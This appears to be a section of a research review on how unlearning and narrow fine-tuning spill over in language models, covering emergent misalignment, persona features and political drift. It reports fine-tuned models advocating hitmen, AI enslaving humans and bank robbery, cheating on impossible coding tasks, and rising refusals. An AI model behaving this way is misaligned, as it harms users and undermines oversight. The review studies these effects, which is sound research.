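Unlike sentence form and common words, overlap between internal representations isn't visible in the text. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, tested whether removing knowledge of some entities damages knowledge of others with similar representations. Their measure of overlap discounts what most representations share, as ROME's formula does.

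The study covered general facts, medical terms and demographic groups, with two models and two unlearning methods, for 12 settings in total. Another language model graded answers about what each entity is, what category it belongs to and what it is associated with, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues then compared requests to remove overlapping entities with random requests of the same size. The average drops were:

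| Entities in the request | Drop for the unrequested entities under study | Drop for unrelated controls |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping with the entities under study | 0.331 | 0.082 |
| Random | 0.052 | 0.027 |

Overlapping requests lowered the scores of the entities under study six times as much as random requests did. The drops ranged from 0.33 to 0.57 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.15 to 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Unrequested entities sometimes lost more than requested ones. For demographic groups in the Llama model, gradient ascent lowered scores by 0.569 for unrequested entities and by 0.405 for requested ones. In one example, a damaged model only repeated the word "known" when asked what Nintendo is.

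The random requests are the same size as the overlapping ones, but the model may not have forgotten the requested entities equally thoroughly in both cases. Overlapping requests also harmed the unrelated controls three times as much as random ones did, so they were probably more disruptive in general. General disruption can't explain the whole difference, because the entities under study lost four times as much as the controls after overlapping requests and only twice as much after random ones.

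The results are good evidence that internal overlap predicts losses, but much weaker evidence that the losses reach semantically unrelated entities. The names in each overlapping pair had little spelling in common, but their embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.657. Gong and colleagues counted concepts as unrelated only below cutoffs of 0.15 to 0.40, although scores for short names may not be comparable with scores for descriptions. Li and colleagues call the similarity moderate and argue that a reviewer could still see such entities as unrelated. They do not report the same score for random requests, so related meanings could explain part of the extra damage.

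Gentler unlearning does not remove the requested entities while sparing the unrequested ones. In one experiment, Li and colleagues increased the number of passes through the forget data from one to eight. The average drop grew from 0.033 to 0.800 for requested entities and from 0.066 to 0.855 for unrequested ones, while the drop for unrelated controls never exceeded 0.135.

### Can unlearning spare what surrounds the target?

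If the forget and retain terms pull the weights in opposite directions, changing λ only trades one kind of loss for another. Some recent methods change the direction of the training step instead. Let u be the gradient of the forget term in the objective and r that of the retain term. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves forgetting also harms the retained text. The conflicting part can be subtracted:

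u′ = u − (u · r / r · r) r

For example, if u is (1, −0.5) and r is (0, 1), then u′ is (1, 0). A small step along u′ still removes the target but leaves the loss on the retained text unchanged.

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) reports that a model kept 44.6% of its original MMLU performance after unlearning the WMDP biology material with an ordinary combination of losses. Correcting conflicting gradients raised this to 94.0%, and a refinement raised it to 96.0%, with comparable forgetting. Most of the drop in MMLU performance in the ordinary run was therefore avoidable, so it is weak evidence about whether the model's other knowledge depended on biology. Like the original objective, though, the correction protects only what the retained text represents.

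Retained examples close to the target are harder to protect. *Machine Unlearning under Retain–Forget Entanglement* proposes a method that first removes the target while preserving less related examples, then uses a gradient projection to limit the damage to closely related ones.

A model can also retain unrelated knowledge but fail to use it when the forgotten subject appears in the prompt. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RA²* using RMU, the unlearning method published with the WMDP benchmark. The unlearned model scored 56.4% on MMLU, but only 29.4%, barely above guessing, on the same questions when a WMDP question preceded each one. In another example, the model could name chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced nonsense when the prompt began with a harmless preface about biosecurity.

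Ling and colleagues attribute this to where unlearning moves the activations. RMU pushes activations on forgotten text away from their usual values without ensuring that later layers can use the result. Ling and colleagues' method instead moves them towards nearby activations that the model produces on retained text. It scored 56.6% on MMLU alone and 43.0% with a preceding WMDP question, halving the loss. A subject may therefore look independent of the target when MMLU questions are asked one at a time, even though the model fails on it when the two appear together.

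Repairing the damage from unlearning can also restore knowledge that the model was supposed to forget. Li and colleagues retrained their models on the damaged entities and subtracted any part of the gradient that would also restore the entities they wanted removed. In the Llama model, the damaged entities recovered to an average score of 0.778, compared with about 0.84 originally. But the entities that were supposed to be forgotten also partly recovered, with their score rising from 0.294 to 0.585 in one setting. Where two entities share representations, protecting one can therefore make the other harder to remove.

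### Which target knowledge survives?

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether a fact's connections to other facts predict whether it survives unlearning. They built one network of entities from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking entities that the text mentions together. The score that mattered most in their analysis measures how close the entities in a prompt are to the most prominent ones in the network:

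entanglement = Σ (mentions of the entity in the prompt) × 0.85^(steps to the nearest prominent entity)

A prompt that mentions one prominent entity and another two steps away scores 1 + 0.85², or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, models recalled more when this score was higher, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Shah and colleagues then applied two unlearning methods to four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. The first, which trains the model to give generic continuations in place of the target knowledge, weakened the correlation to 0.16 to 0.33, so well-connected knowledge was still more likely to survive. The second, which uses gradient ascent and penalises changes on retained text, reversed the correlation in every model and both subjects, to between −0.14 and −0.25, meaning that well-connected knowledge was more likely to be lost.

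Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages them repeatedly. This fits the training-step formula if the overlaps mostly have the same sign. Their explanation also implies that the effect of entanglement depends on the unlearning method, so entanglement does not always make knowledge hard to remove.

The best predictive model reached an AUC of 0.834 on prompts held out from its training. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. This predictor also used the unlearning method, the language model's size and the subject, and its data included answers from models before unlearning. Some of its accuracy therefore comes from distinguishing models before and after unlearning. A simpler predictor reached 0.799 on held-out prompts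 from the same two subjects. When Shah and colleagues trained it on one subject and tested it on the other, its AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.69.

The entanglement score also rises with the number of names in a prompt, and extra names can help a model recall an answer for reasons unrelated to how it stores the fact. Both networks contain only entities from the subject the model was meant to forget. The study therefore shows that connections within a subject affect what survives unlearning, but it does not test whether knowledge of an unrelated subject can help part of the target knowledge survive.

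## How far does training on a narrow task spread?

Editing and unlearning target a model's knowledge, whereas fine-tuning usually targets its behavior, such as its tone or the kind of code it writes. Spillover from fine-tuning can therefore appear in answers on any subject, rather than as a gap in one, and a test of knowledge such as MMLU may not detect it. In four recent cases, a behavior learned in fine-tuning spread well beyond the domain of the training data. Whether these cases count against inferring mechanistic independence from semantic unrelatedness depends on whether the domains were really unrelated or only had different labels.

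### Insecure code

In the best-known case, first released as a preprint in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). In each example, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers removed comments and variable names that might have hinted at security.

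The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as intended. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, how to make money quickly, and what a user fed up with her husband should do. Some answers recommended hiring a hitman or claimed AI should enslave humans. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to human values, compared with 0% before fine-tuning.

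GPT-4o also judged the answers, scoring each from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the analysis left out answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. Since incoherent answers didn't count, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the 20%.

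The 20% figure is a poor guide for the weak form of the inference, though, because the eight questions were a selection and the rate depends heavily on which questions the researchers ask. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee pointed out that misalignment dropped on 48 further questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. On those, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied that they aimed to show that the effect exists, and that GPT-4.1, a newer model, had much higher rates on the same questions.

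The rate of misaligned answers also varies between models. GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time on the original questions, while GPT-4o-mini hardly ever did. Other researchers found rates of up to 40% after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

The form of a question also affects how much misalignment appears. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python strings, misalignment rose in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had shown none on the ordinary questions. They saw the same pattern after training GPT-4o on number sequences, often containing numbers such as 666 and 911, that another copy of the model had written under instructions to be evil. Misalignment was strongest when the questions had the same structure as the training examples. As in Chang and Lee's unlearning experiments,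 training had more effect on questions about distant subjects when those questions looked like the training data.

### The same code, for a legitimate reason

Betley and colleagues compared these models with controls. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did "jailbroken" models, which were trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to harmless ones. This suggests that the effect is more than a loss of safety training. Training on insecure code also had this effect on a model with no previous safety training.

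The third control is the most informative for the inference. It used the same insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned on the ordinary questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) later confirmed that models trained this way write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original prompts, so they had learned the task.

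The assistant's replies contain insecure code in both datasets, but only one dataset changed the marriage advice. Topic can't explain the difference, because insecure code is no closer in meaning to marriage advice when a teacher asks for it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent a reader would perceive behind the replies. Adding a security hole to a stranger's program without telling them suggests malice or indifference, while supplying a requested example does not.

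The referee's more modest reading was that the classroom requests may have acted as a cue, and the model learned to confine whatever it had picked up to conversations with that cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It put the eight questions inside a message about preparing class materials, with a note that the request was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom dataset had been almost perfectly aligned on the plain questions, but with this wording they gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. *Inoculation Prompting* found a small effect of the same kind after telling the model only that the user was teaching a class on cybersecurity.

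This result partly supports the referee. If perceived intent explained all of the spread, a note declaring a legitimate purpose should not have made the answers worse. But 7.1% is far below the roughly 50% that GPT-4.1 reached on plain questions after training on the original dataset, and GPT-4o reached only 0.3% on the same test. The legitimate reason seems to have prevented most of the spread and made some of the rest appear only when a cue is present.

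### Were the questions really unrelated to code?

Before the result was known, most people would have called insecure code and advice about a husband unrelated. One referee found the generalisation very surprising because the two look so different on the surface, and Betley and colleagues report that it surprised researchers in the field. Since relatedness must be decided beforehand, the strong form of the claim fails in this case.

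The answer is less clear when distance is measured in the network's activations. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded six models' activations on the training prompts and on 822 real user prompts, then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or one of three kinds of bad advice. Another model scored how evil their answers to the user prompts were. The closer a prompt's activations had been to the average for the training prompts, the more evil the answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evil score averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

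The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts a prompt's score. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which smooths out much of the variation between prompts, and they reported the layer with the strongest correlation. They also used only prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully. Still, the trend appeared across many layers and in all 12 combinations.

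This gives the weak form some support, because misalignment faded with distance. But the distance is between activations, which reflect more than a prompt's subject. When Li and colleagues changed the format of training data but not its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. For the three advice datasets, open-ended user prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data. An engineer who knew only that code and marriage are different subjects could not have predicted which answers would change.

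### Goblins outside the Nerdy personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more harmless habit in ChatGPT. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The increase was even larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the habit to Nerdy, an optional personality with instructions to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins.

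These shares imply that goblin mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy setting as without it (66.7/2.5 compared with 33.3/97.5). A third of all mentions came from conversations without the setting.

The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions of those words rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them.

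Similar relative increases can correspond to very different absolute increases. If the share of answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 5% with the Nerdy instructions and from 0.01% to 0.05% without them, both rates would have risen fivefold, but the habit would still be a hundred times as common with the instructions. So the habit could be concentrated in one setting and still spread outside it. A check for absolute changes might have missed the spread until the word was common enough for users to complain.

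The habit can spread from answers given with the Nerdy instructions to answers given without them because the same weights produce both. It can also spread through reused outputs, since developers often train models on answers that earlier models wrote. If some of the rewarded answers that mention goblins enter the next round of fine-tuning data, the next model learns the habit from them as ordinary text, with no reward and possibly no Nerdy instructions attached. It then mentions goblins more often, and those answers can enter the data again. OpenAI found many examples containing the two words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics.

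GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause, and eventually added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from each route. The data route would work even if the two behaviours shared no parts of the network, so spillover between successive models is weaker evidence against mechanistic independence than spillover within one training run. The parallel rise during training is better evidence that the behaviours share parts, although OpenAI reports no comparison run without the reward.

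This case provides little evidence about unrelated subjects, because the assistant answers the same kinds of questions with and without the Nerdy instructions. A playful metaphor fits almost any subject, so the behaviour that spread was the same one OpenAI had rewarded. The mistake was to expect that behaviour only when the Nerdy instructions were present.

### Good behaviour spreads too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to produce useful spillover. They wrote realistic conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. These conversations made up 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. A baseline model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

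The model with the extra conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and health not used in training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

The training covered 12 domains, so this result alone doesn't show that anything spread between them, but two narrower runs do. In one, the extra 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 non-health evaluations, by 11.3 points on average over all 19. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can only appear to succeed by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a test of general misalignment also improved, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the other run, the researchers removed all health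 and science conversations, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then kept the conversations from the main experiment but changed the reward to favour general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the original reward had led to significant improvements on seven. As with the insecure code, both runs had the same subject matter but only one had broad effects, so what the training encouraged the model to do with the subject mattered more than the subject itself.

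One unwelcome side effect was more frequent refusals. The model refused 23.9% of requests in the safety evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. More refusals can raise a safety score without better judgement, but the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that neither model had refused, so refusals aren't the main explanation for the improvement.

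Some gains had no obvious connection to the traits. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 on software engineering tasks. These gains could be spillover, or the run may have produced a slightly better model for some other reason. The published error bars cover variation between test questions, not between training runs, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

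Jagadeesh and colleagues say that the transfer from health initially surprised them, but health and the other tests were unrelated only in subject. Deception is a way of behaving that can occur in any subject, and a reward for admitting uncertainty to a patient is already a reward for honesty. Across existing models, scores on the researchers' trait evaluation had a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores on a standard deception test, which suggests that the two measure much the same thing. The coding result is a more convincing example of distant spillover, because cheating on an impossible programming task has less in common with giving careful medical advice.

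A last experiment ran in the opposite direction. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice, one that had already had the beneficial training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Scores fell as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Evaluation | Without reinforcement learning | After beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
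| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first model was damaged as much outside medicine as within it, while most of the damage to the second stayed near the target. The effects of the same narrow data can evidently spread widely or hardly at all, depending on the model's earlier training. The comparison can't show that the beneficial conversations were responsible for the difference, since ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

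### Economics questions with a political lean

The training data in the insecure-code experiment was harmful, even if it didn't seem so. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used data that a company might reasonably choose. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each in dry academic prose, once with a right-leaning emphasis on free markets, once with a left-leaning emphasis, and once with a balanced one. The answers were factually defensible, stayed on economics and did not mention parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

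After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on one set of answers, Graham and colleagues asked about other topics and had a judge model place each answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). They measured

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Graham and colleagues used about 500 prompts, on subjects from criminal justice to technology habits. The right-leaning model shifted by an average of −0.186 on topics outside the training data, and the left-leaning one by +0.168. The largest shifts were on political topics, but answers about food and holidays shifted too. Answers to questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed, so the effect was not just a general change in how the model answers. The pattern was nearly the same with three other judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and in a version of the test that needed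 no judge because the model had to choose between two options.

Putting five of the training examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, produced most of the same shift on economics questions but much less of it on other topics, especially for the right-leaning model. The examples did indicate the direction of the wider shift, though not its full size, so prompting with them can give a warning that takes little compute.

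The right-leaning model's extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that probe hard-right views, but it also rose from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that probe hard-left views. A shift to the right can't explain the second increase, so the training probably also weakened the model's reluctance to take extreme positions of any kind. A model trained on just 100 answers that favoured country music scored 0.65 on the hard-right prompts, far more than the economics model.

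Training on 50 answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, produced 90% of the left-leaning economics model's shift. Tone alone could also change a model's behavior. In a related experiment, Graham and colleagues trained a model on accurate food safety facts written in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model became more credulous about health and pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions. However, its scores on the supposedly neutral questions also shifted, by 0.27 on the same kind of scale, so part of the measured change may be the tone spreading.

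The size of the economics effect varies considerably. In Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion weights, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the left-leaning model's shift, though it stayed significant on all ten political and social dimensions. The right-leaning model's shift stayed significant on only two. On an outside opinion survey, the partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 and 0.07. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one point of the original for all these models, so a capability test would not have detected the shifts.

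Taxes and criminal justice are different subjects, but a person's view of one helps predict their view of the other, and a model trained on human writing could easily have learned this correlation. Kozlowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in steering, where side effects followed associations that people also make. Political topics are therefore a doubtful example of unrelated domains, since a political scientist could have identified the link in advance, even though comparing the topics' labels would miss it.

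One result is harder to excuse in this way. Graham and colleagues asked the economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The table gives the share of choices that went to the option associated with "right", with the range over three versions of each model:

| Choice | Before fine-tuning | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning economics |
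|---|---|---|---|
| Right over left | 0.45 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.36–0.38 |
| Clockwise over counterclockwise | 0.59 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Starboard over port | 0.47 | 0.58–0.62 | 0.35–0.47 |
| East over west | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Tax policy is unrelated to which way to turn at a fork, but the word "right" probably links them because it is used for both politics and direction, much as "bank" is used for both finance and rivers. Graham and colleagues suspect a shallow association between words because the results for east and west did not change at all.

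## What carries a change from one subject to another?

When a model trained on a narrow harmful task becomes harmful on other subjects, researchers call the result emergent misalignment. As the classroom control in the insecure-code experiments showed, the topic of the training data can't explain it. Three other explanations have substantial evidence behind them, and they make different predictions:

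| Explanation | What connects the subjects | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trait | The model represents a kind of character who would give both answers | Suppressing the trait stops the spread, and data that implies no bad character causes little |
| Nearby features | Features of the training data point in similar directions to harmful features | The spread grows with cosine similarity |
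| Easier solution | A general change fits the narrow data at less cost than a specific one | A narrow solution exists, but training needs extra capacity or pressure to find it |

The simpler idea that fine-tuning just wears away safety training does not fit the evidence well. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, on secure or insecure code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. All four resulting models moved back towards the model's state before instruction tuning by about the same amount, but only the one trained on insecure code with LoRA became broadly misaligned.

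### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and fine-tuning on any one of them made the model broadly misaligned. After training on wrong car advice, for example, it responded to a user who needed money quickly with advice to rob a bank.

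To see what had changed inside the model, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from its middle layer. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 features whose activation had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o along each one and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while keeping at least 90% of answers coherent.

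The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. It activates most on speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and in chats on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving the model a character to play. Adding the feature's direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

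Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including malicious ones. When the model is trained on wrong car advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss by making that advice more likely, but it also makes bad advice about money and marriage more likely. The subjects would then be related in a way that comparing their topics would not reveal.

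Retraining gives some further support. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, only 0.5% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. Yet it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. The broad trait and the narrow skill therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

But the trait has several components. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, and different features cause different kinds of harm. Steering along the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering along a satire feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code talked more about control and invading privacy, and models trained on wrong advice gave more harmful advice. No model's mix of behaviours matched that produced by any single feature.

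*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned. In Gemma 3 27B, steering the aligned model along one feature associated with "evil" or "uncensored" jailbreak characters made 62% of its answers misaligned.

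Steering hard enough in any direction might produce harmful answers, so they also steered with features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had shifted most. In three models, these produced an average of 0.06 to 0.20% misaligned answers, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for features chosen because their descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. About a fifth of the features chosen by description worked, so the descriptions are a useful but unreliable guide.

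Steering a feature can cause misalignment even if fine-tuning doesn't cause misalignment through that feature. How much fine-tuning shifted a feature did not predict how much misalignment steering that feature caused. In two of the four models, subtracting the feature that most strongly induced misalignment failed to realign the fine-tuned versions across all three subjects.

Vetter and colleagues' last experiment is harder for the shared-trait explanation to account for. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but it did occur when they fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content. Activating the persona during training is evidently not enough to cause it reliably.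 Perhaps a model learns only to describe villains from stories about them, and needs to see villainous answers to users to learn that the assistant is a villain. The experiment changed the wording as well as the format, however, so the wording that language models tend to use could also be responsible.

### Taking the trait away

A stronger test of the shared trait is to remove it before training can use it. Nadaf (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf ran the same reply through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt had described the speaker.

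Nadaf summarised this difference with four directions for each of four subjects. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets about 0.0008. Directions for writing style overlapped more, at 0.80, as expected, since formal writing looks much the same in any subject. The shared persona directions overlapped with the shared style directions by only 0.18, so they mostly don't represent style.

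Removing the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This result is weaker evidence for a shared trait than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow task. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice in the training data fell from 0.902 to zero. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice in one subject has nothing to carry over to others, so the experiment can't show that only the spread depends on the trait. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 36%. The remaining misalignment may depend on something else, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

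Drake and Eberstadt found a case where opposing the trait increased misalignment. They took a direction that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones and steered models away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in Qwen2.5-32B and from about 24% to 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering along random directions did not raise it. Nadaf notes that steering away from a direction differs from removing it. Removal leaves training nothing to adjust along that direction, whereas training can compensate for a constant push away from it. Even so, a simple version of the shared-trait explanation, in which less of the trait always means less spread, can't be right.

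The classroom contrast may not hold in every model. In Nadaf's experiments, the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the classroom version, but the first step on harmless chat data pushed it further than either. After training on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the classroom version. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order in GPT-4o. The best argument that implied intent matters therefore rests mostly on results from larger models.

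### Features that point in similar directions

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain the spread by superposition instead. Let h be the model's activations and d_code the direction of a feature for insecure code. Suppose that training on insecure code moves the activations a distance α along this direction:

Δh ≈ α d_code

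The reading for any other feature j, with direction d_j, then changes by

Δf_j = d_j · Δh ≈ α (d_j · d_code)

This is the same arithmetic as in steering, except that training supplies the push.

The derivation assumes that the push also occurs on prompts unrelated to code. This may not hold, because a model could in principle learn to shift its activations only when someone asks for code. There is some evidence for the assumption, however. Minegishi and colleagues found that activations on the test questions, which do not mention code, moved towards both the insecure-code features and the toxic ones as training went on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports moderate to high overlap between the shifts that fine-tuning causes on training prompts and on test prompts.

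To measure proximity, Minegishi and colleagues picked the 100 SAE features that best distinguished insecure from secure code, and the 100 that best distinguished toxic from harmless text. They then averaged the highest cosine similarities between the two sets. They did the same for the features that marked secure code, and counted misaligned answers after training on each kind of code:

| Model | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Misaligned answers, insecure code | Misaligned answers, secure code |
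|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

Within each model, insecure code is more similar to the toxic features than secure code is, and it causes more misalignment. Wrong advice on health, careers and law shows the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B. Across models, however, similarity does not predict misalignment well. Llama-3.1 8B has the highest similarity but about a third as many misaligned answers as Gemma-2 2B. The rank correlation between similarity and misaligned answers is only 0.3, though five models are too few for a reliable estimate. The similarities may also not be comparable across models, because each model has its own SAE and number of dimensions.

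The secure-code column is a bigger problem for the proximity explanation. Training Gemma-2 2B on secure code produced 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as training on insecure code, even though the secure-code features were hardly closer to the toxic features than expected by chance. In the model's 2,304-dimensional space, the closest of 100 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.05. Something other than proximity must account for those 56 answers, perhaps general damage to a small model.

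The same comparison with chance suggests that the overlap for insecure code is not just a random result of crowding. Random directions would almost never produce an average of 0.21, and insecure code was closer than secure code in all five models. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code and hostile language have similar directions because people often discuss insecure coding in informal forums where hostile language is also common. They offer this as an intuition and did not measure it in the training text. If this is correct, the change spreads through superposition, but the underlying cause is a hidden relation between the subjects. Researchers could then look for such relations in the training text, which wouldn't work for overlaps that vary randomly between training runs.

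Their most practical evidence is a filtering test. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half closest to the toxic features, and trained Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and removing the half that a language model judged worst left 59.

The geometric filter probably selected a particularly harmful subset of examples, rather than merely removing the insecure code, which any good classifier could do. If it had removed most of the insecure code, the model trained on the remaining data should have been worse at predicting such code than one trained on a random half. Instead, its perplexity on insecure code was slightly lower, at 1.760 compared with 1.766, while the language model's filter raised perplexity to 1.820. The geometric filter's advantage of two answers over the language model's filter is too small to mean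 anything.

None of this shows that proximity causes the spread. Minegishi and colleagues call their analysis "primarily correlational" because they did not test what happens when features are moved closer together or further apart. The classroom control also counts against the simplest version of their account. In that version, the same insecure code should strengthen the same code features whatever reason the user gives, yet in GPT-4o the reason made a large difference. Explaining this would require adding features for the user's situation or the assistant's intent, which would bring the account close to the shared-trait explanation.

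### Why training might prefer the broad change

Neither explanation accounts for why training would produce a general trait when it could teach the model to give bad advice in only one subject. Soligo, Turner and colleagues have argued that the general solution is easier to learn. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the researchers first extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Steering the original model along this direction could make it misaligned, and the researchers also removed the direction from that fine-tuned version and two others. Later work presented broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss.

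A small calculation shows how a general solution could win. Suppose that two adjustable weights can make bad medical advice more likely. One, g, turns up a general trait that already has a strong effect on the output, and the other, n, acts only on medical questions and has a weaker effect:

effect on medical answers = 3g + n

The gradient is (3, 1), so each training step changes g, the weight on the general trait, three times as much as n, the weight on the specific route. Each unit of g also has three times the effect, so the general trait produces nine tenths of the total effect. Reaching an effect of 3 takes a weight change of 1 through the trait alone, or 3 through the specific route alone. The trait also changes answers about marriage, but the training data contains no questions about marriage, so the loss doesn't penalize those changes.

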